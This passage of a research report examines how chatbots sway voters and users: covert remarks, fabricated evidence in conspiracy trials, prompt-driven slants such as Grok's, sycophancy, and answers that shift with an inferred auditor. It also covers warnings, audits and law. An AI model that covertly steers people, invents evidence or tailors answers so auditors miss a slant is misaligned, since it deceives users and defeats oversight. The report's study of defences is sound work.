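| Eight weeks of covert remarks | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |

The weaker method has the larger total effect because it applies to 40 times as many people. The assumed 1% for overt conversations is in line with the response to campaign texts and to the advertisements that Chen and colleagues tested. For covert remarks, the 40% is the share of voters who use the chatbot, including those with whom it never raises the subject, because the 1-point figure already counts them. A single company would need a very large share of the market to reach 40% of voters.

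The 1-point estimate could not be distinguished from zero. Its plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the total could be anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.5. The overt result is much more certain on the day of the conversation, but the effect may fade. If 38% of it lasted a month, as the figures from Chen and colleagues suggest, the total would fall from 0.21 to 0.08 points.

Both totals are also too high for a company that wants everyone to support the same policy. In the trial, the chatbot always argued against the person's own position, so everyone could move towards its side. If a company promoted basic income, many users would already support it and have less scope to shift. Support for candidates is even harder to change. Lin and colleagues found effects of up to about 3 points on US voting intentions, which at a reach of 1% would move the total by only up to about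 0.03 points.

A shift of a few tenths of a point can still decide a close election. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 percentage points. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, so if 0.4% of voters switched in the same direction, the margin would change by 0.8 points.

If both parties use campaign chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out. But nothing automatically offsets a slant in a popular chatbot, because its users may not talk to any other chatbot, and rival models trained on similar text may have the same slant.

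### Judges, school boards and ballot measures

Chatbots could have the most influence in contests that few people follow. According to Anthropic, users wanted Claude's help comparing the options or picking one far more often for judicial races and ballot measures than for better-known contests. Voters have often heard little about these candidates and proposals, so they have less information to weigh against the chatbot's answer. Lin and colleagues' chatbots likewise had a far larger effect on views on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs than on the choice between Harris and Trump.

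The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a leading persuasion researcher who worked on several of the trials in earlier sections, used an AI to decide how to vote in a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew local politics better agreed with his reasoning.

This may well have been a better-informed vote than he would otherwise have cast. But suppose that 10% of voters in a school board election asked a chatbot whom to choose, and that a slant changed the answer for one in five of them. If they all followed the advice, 2% of the votes would change. Rand warned of a different problem, that AI tends to mirror the user's own biases. Mirroring would push voters in different directions, so it would change the overall result less than a slant in one direction, even if it made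 many individual choices worse.

### Changes that opinion surveys miss

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most studies treat persuasion as a short-term change of attitude. They define it as a process over time that includes changes in behaviour, lasting changes in belief and new habits of looking for information. For example, someone who starts asking a chatbot about the council instead of reading a local newspaper may give the same answers in an opinion survey as before, even though the chatbot will now supply much of the information behind their future opinions.

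Some evidence suggests that such habits can change. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who picked their own topics became more likely to choose an AI for personal conversations. However, a habit of asking a chatbot does not show that its answers change what people believe.

Wardle and colleagues also argue that averages hide differences in how people see a chatbot. They read transcripts from Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. One told the chatbot that it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows". This gives the sceptics some support, since people with strong views may be even less patient with a chatbot when nobody is paying them to listen. The transcripts come from single conversations, so they cannot show whether long use reduces this resistance.

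Slow influence could also affect nearly everyone at once. Tomaino and Jung began their research by asking whether people could eventually adopt AI's biases, although their experiments tested only single conversations. If most people used models with the same slant for years, researchers would have few unexposed people to compare them with. A survey might show public opinion changing gradually, but not how much of the change came from chatbots.

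Campaigns may also keep their most effective methods secret. In 2016 the Trump campaign publicly dismissed the use of data while relying heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data from the firm Cambridge Analytica. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) uses this example to argue that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become public until 2027 or later. Learning that a campaign used a method would still not show that it worked. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to personal data did little to make them more persuasive.

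The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the largest persuasion trials, also considers the real-world impact uncertain. A comparison like the one between states with early and late primaries could reduce that uncertainty. If a provider released a new model in some regions a few months before others, researchers could survey people in both and see whether their opinions or sources of news diverged. Detecting a shift of 1 percentage point on an evenly divided question would take about 40,000 people in each group.

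## What reduces the risk, and what does each measure cost?

Telling a chatbot to be accurate sharply weakens its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and telling users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can cut its influence by about half. Both measures work best against deliberate persuasion. For slow influence that nobody intended, the main options are repeated outside tests and changes to the chatbot itself. Most of the laws in force barely address this kind of influence.

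### Accuracy rules

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The third tested an accuracy rule by telling the model, in its system prompt, to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

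| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points out of 100) | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed by further training | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the rule, the chatbot raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's own safeguards made no clear difference. The rule made the chatbot almost two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory but left it about as good at arguing against one. Users cannot be relied on to protect themselves, because in the first experiment they rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one.

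The rule worked partly because the model sometimes failed to promote a theory when it was supposed to. This happened in about 15% of such conversations, often because the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the ordinary model's effect.

Under the rule, a chatbot can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under the rule, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points.

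Correcting the false claims afterwards worked well. In the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the chatbot had misled them, and they read rebuttals of its claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came straight after the misleading conversation and addressed the exact claims each person had read. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never get a correction.

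In the fourth experiment, newer models had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points respectively. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build this resistance into the model itself, so that an operator cannot remove it by deleting a line from the system prompt. People who can retrain the model may still be able to remove it, as happened with GPT-4o's safeguards in the first experiment.

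Useful persuasion seems to suffer little, although a chatbot that refuses to argue one side is less helpful to someone preparing for a debate. The larger problem is that much of a chatbot's influence does not depend on false claims. Fact-checking cannot settle who should apologise after a quarrel, and a chatbot can slip remarks about basic income into conversations about other topics without saying anything untrue.

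### Warnings and labels

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warnings reduced the change in views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not clearly add to the effect.

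The warnings may have reduced the change by less than half. The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions. In points, the warnings reduced the change by about 2.1, which is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning.

Longer lessons can also work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the role of a language model in training, which lowered their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI but did not change their trust in AI.

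Labelling a chatbot as an AI does much less to reduce its influence than showing people its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that labels also failed to make written messages less persuasive.

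Disclosing the instructions has a drawback for whoever runs the chatbot, because it led people to rate the chatbot as colder and more manipulative and to find the campaign's methods less acceptable. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction. A dishonest operator would leave its real aim out of the disclosure, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to checks.

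Warnings can also appear during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that flags manipulative passages and explains what goal they may serve. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Those who saw the flags moved 78% less towards that goal. People's general trust in AI fell with or without the flags, so the flags cannot be the only cause.

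In interviews, 12 users of an early version said they read short tags under the messages but rarely opened a panel with more detail, so a useful warning has to be brief. Someone other than a manipulative operator would also have to install it. Flags may also work less well against a subtle slant. The barking cartoon dog that warned people about steering had a smaller effect.

All these tests covered single conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it. When a chatbot flatters users because of how its developer trained it, there may be no hidden instruction to disclose.

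### Do warnings make people distrust accurate answers?

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also make them less likely to accept accurate corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, and told it not to make up evidence. Among people who got no warning, 34.4% gave up their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. On average, the strong warning reduced the shift towards the accurate view by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%.

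The strong warning also lowered people's trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) and made them 0.20 SD less willing to let an AI challenge their views again. People who read it argued back more. A general notice that AI can be biased, without naming a party, made no clear difference to how much people changed their minds.

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. But the trust question was about AI as a whole, and someone can give the same rating as before and still discount the next accurate answer. The experiments did not test the warning on a chatbot that was correcting a mistake.

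In the earlier conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its corrections. A neutral notice about persuasion therefore probably weakens accurate corrections less than an accusation of political bias does. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive a warning or not, and to talk to an accurate or a misleading chatbot. A good warning would reduce the misleading chatbot's influence much more than the accurate one's.

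### Asking the same questions every day

Outsiders can check a chatbot's answers for a new slant without the company's help. They ask it the same list of questions every day, each time in a new conversation, and score the answers. They also ask every question twice on the same day to see how much the answers vary by chance. A lasting change larger than that variation suggests that something about the chatbot has changed. If other chatbots' answers stay the same, the news is unlikely to be the cause.

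Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, did this with five chatbot set-ups for 30 days. They scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to 5 and also judged 15 possible reforms. Two answers from the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Against this background, three changes stood out:

- Mistral's chatbot became milder and much less confident halfway through the month, when the company moved the account to a new interface.
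- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and expected less from the reforms on six days when it also reported a later cutoff for its knowledge.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in September. Nothing in the interface or in its answers about itself revealed the change.

None of these changes looks like an attempt to steer users, but a deliberate slant could be introduced just as quietly. Audits can also be much larger. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024.

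Finding a slant in a chatbot takes far less effort than measuring its effect on people. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot with the hidden instruction brought up basic income in 11% of the conversations that gave it an opportunity. Suppose the ordinary chatbot would have done so in 2%. Auditors would need to ask about 115 suitable questions before the instruction was added and 115 after to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the trial needed thousands of people to estimate the effect on opinions. However, the auditors would have to think to ask about lost jobs and household budgets, because the instruction covered passing remarks in conversations like these.

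They would also have to test the version the public uses. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. The version for businesses ran without these prompts and gave much more neutral answers, so a test of that version alone would have missed the shift.

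An audit of this kind detects changes in a chatbot's slant, so the daily scores will be flat if the slant has been the same since launch. Auditors can also compare the chatbot's answers with those of other chatbots or with opinion polls, but people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

### How memory hides a slant from auditors

Chatbots answer regular users differently from strangers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Auditors who used only the default wording would therefore learn little about the answers such a user sees.

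Stored memories can have a similar effect without the user mentioning anything. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six models on questions about the 2026 midterms, using identical search results and varying only a stored note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made the models 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among their first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media made them cite sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims more often, by 6.3 points.

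Memory can also make a chatbot more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in some models, though not in Llama 4 Scout. A chatbot's behaviour may also change over several weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1's responses shifted steadily over the four weeks of conversations that Hwang and colleagues collected. For example, when people were in distress, it became more likely to set boundaries, push back or refer them elsewhere. That change may be welcome, but a test on a single day would not have detected it.

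Auditors can create test accounts with invented histories and use them for weeks, but each added account produces more answers to collect and analyse. Asking 100 questions twice a day produces 200 answers a day with one invented user and 4,000 with 20. Hagar's software makes this easier by letting researchers change one memory and hold everything else fixed, but it runs on an open system, and companies do not usually give outsiders that much control over their products. Real users could donate their conversations instead, but they would give up some privacy.

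### Less flattery, less warmth and more breaks

Developers can train chatbots to flatter less. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies in a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The test did not measure how much the change helped users.

Sycophancy is harder to stop once a conversation is under way. In a test Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models took over real conversations that had already gone wrong, for example because an older model had been too agreeable. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

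Changing how a chatbot stores memories can also reduce sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares short notes about earlier conversations with the original text. On moral questions, the rate of sycophancy was 31.2% with the notes and 21.4% with the original text. Using the original text costs more because the model has to process more words for each reply.

Some users object to such changes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, people who missed the older model's warmth protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. It then made GPT-5 friendlier. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protesters may therefore have been a small group, although most users did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not choose GPT-4o by then.

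Limiting relationship-seeking seems to hurt the company more than the average user. In the companion trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth made the chatbot more engaging but did not improve people's mental health. A company that makes its chatbot more reserved may lose customers to a warmer rival. Lonely users may also lose something they value.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test and defined the right behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that follows users would be.

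The evidence for breaks is weaker still. ChatGPT has suggested them during long sessions since August 2025, but OpenAI did not publish results showing that they help. Reminders cost little to provide, but users can easily dismiss them. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who used it longer each day tended to be lonelier, but nobody knows whether shorter sessions would have helped.

### What the law requires in December 2026

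The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban applies only if a case meets several conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

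Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's ban could in principle cover slow and unintended influence, because a technique need only have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective, and the preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. But the threshold for significant harm is high. A shift of one percentage point in support for basic income, or slightly less satisfaction with one's friends, would hardly count as significant harm to anyone. A chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions for weeks would be a stronger case, but a regulator would still have to show that it used a banned technique and that this was likely to cause the harm.

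Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that this disclosure will do little to reduce persuasion. They consider the EU's rules on political advertising a better model. Those rules require advertisers to name their sponsors, but they do not govern chatbots.

In the United States, New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind all users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. The law lets people injured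 by a violation sue for damages.

These laws may help in a crisis, but they do little about gradual influence. In the companion trial, people became sadder about parting from a chatbot they used for only minutes a day, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder.

China's rules come closest to addressing slow influence. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly people. Just Security describes the rules as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment itself, while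 US state laws focus on protecting children and preventing suicide.

A company can create attachment without meaning to, so rules of this kind could cover influence that companies don't intend. But they exclude customer-service chatbots and other services without ongoing emotional interaction, so they miss most of the steering that customers might face. The rules also restrict content and list national security among their aims. This gives the government influence over what companion chatbots tell users, which could itself slant what they say.
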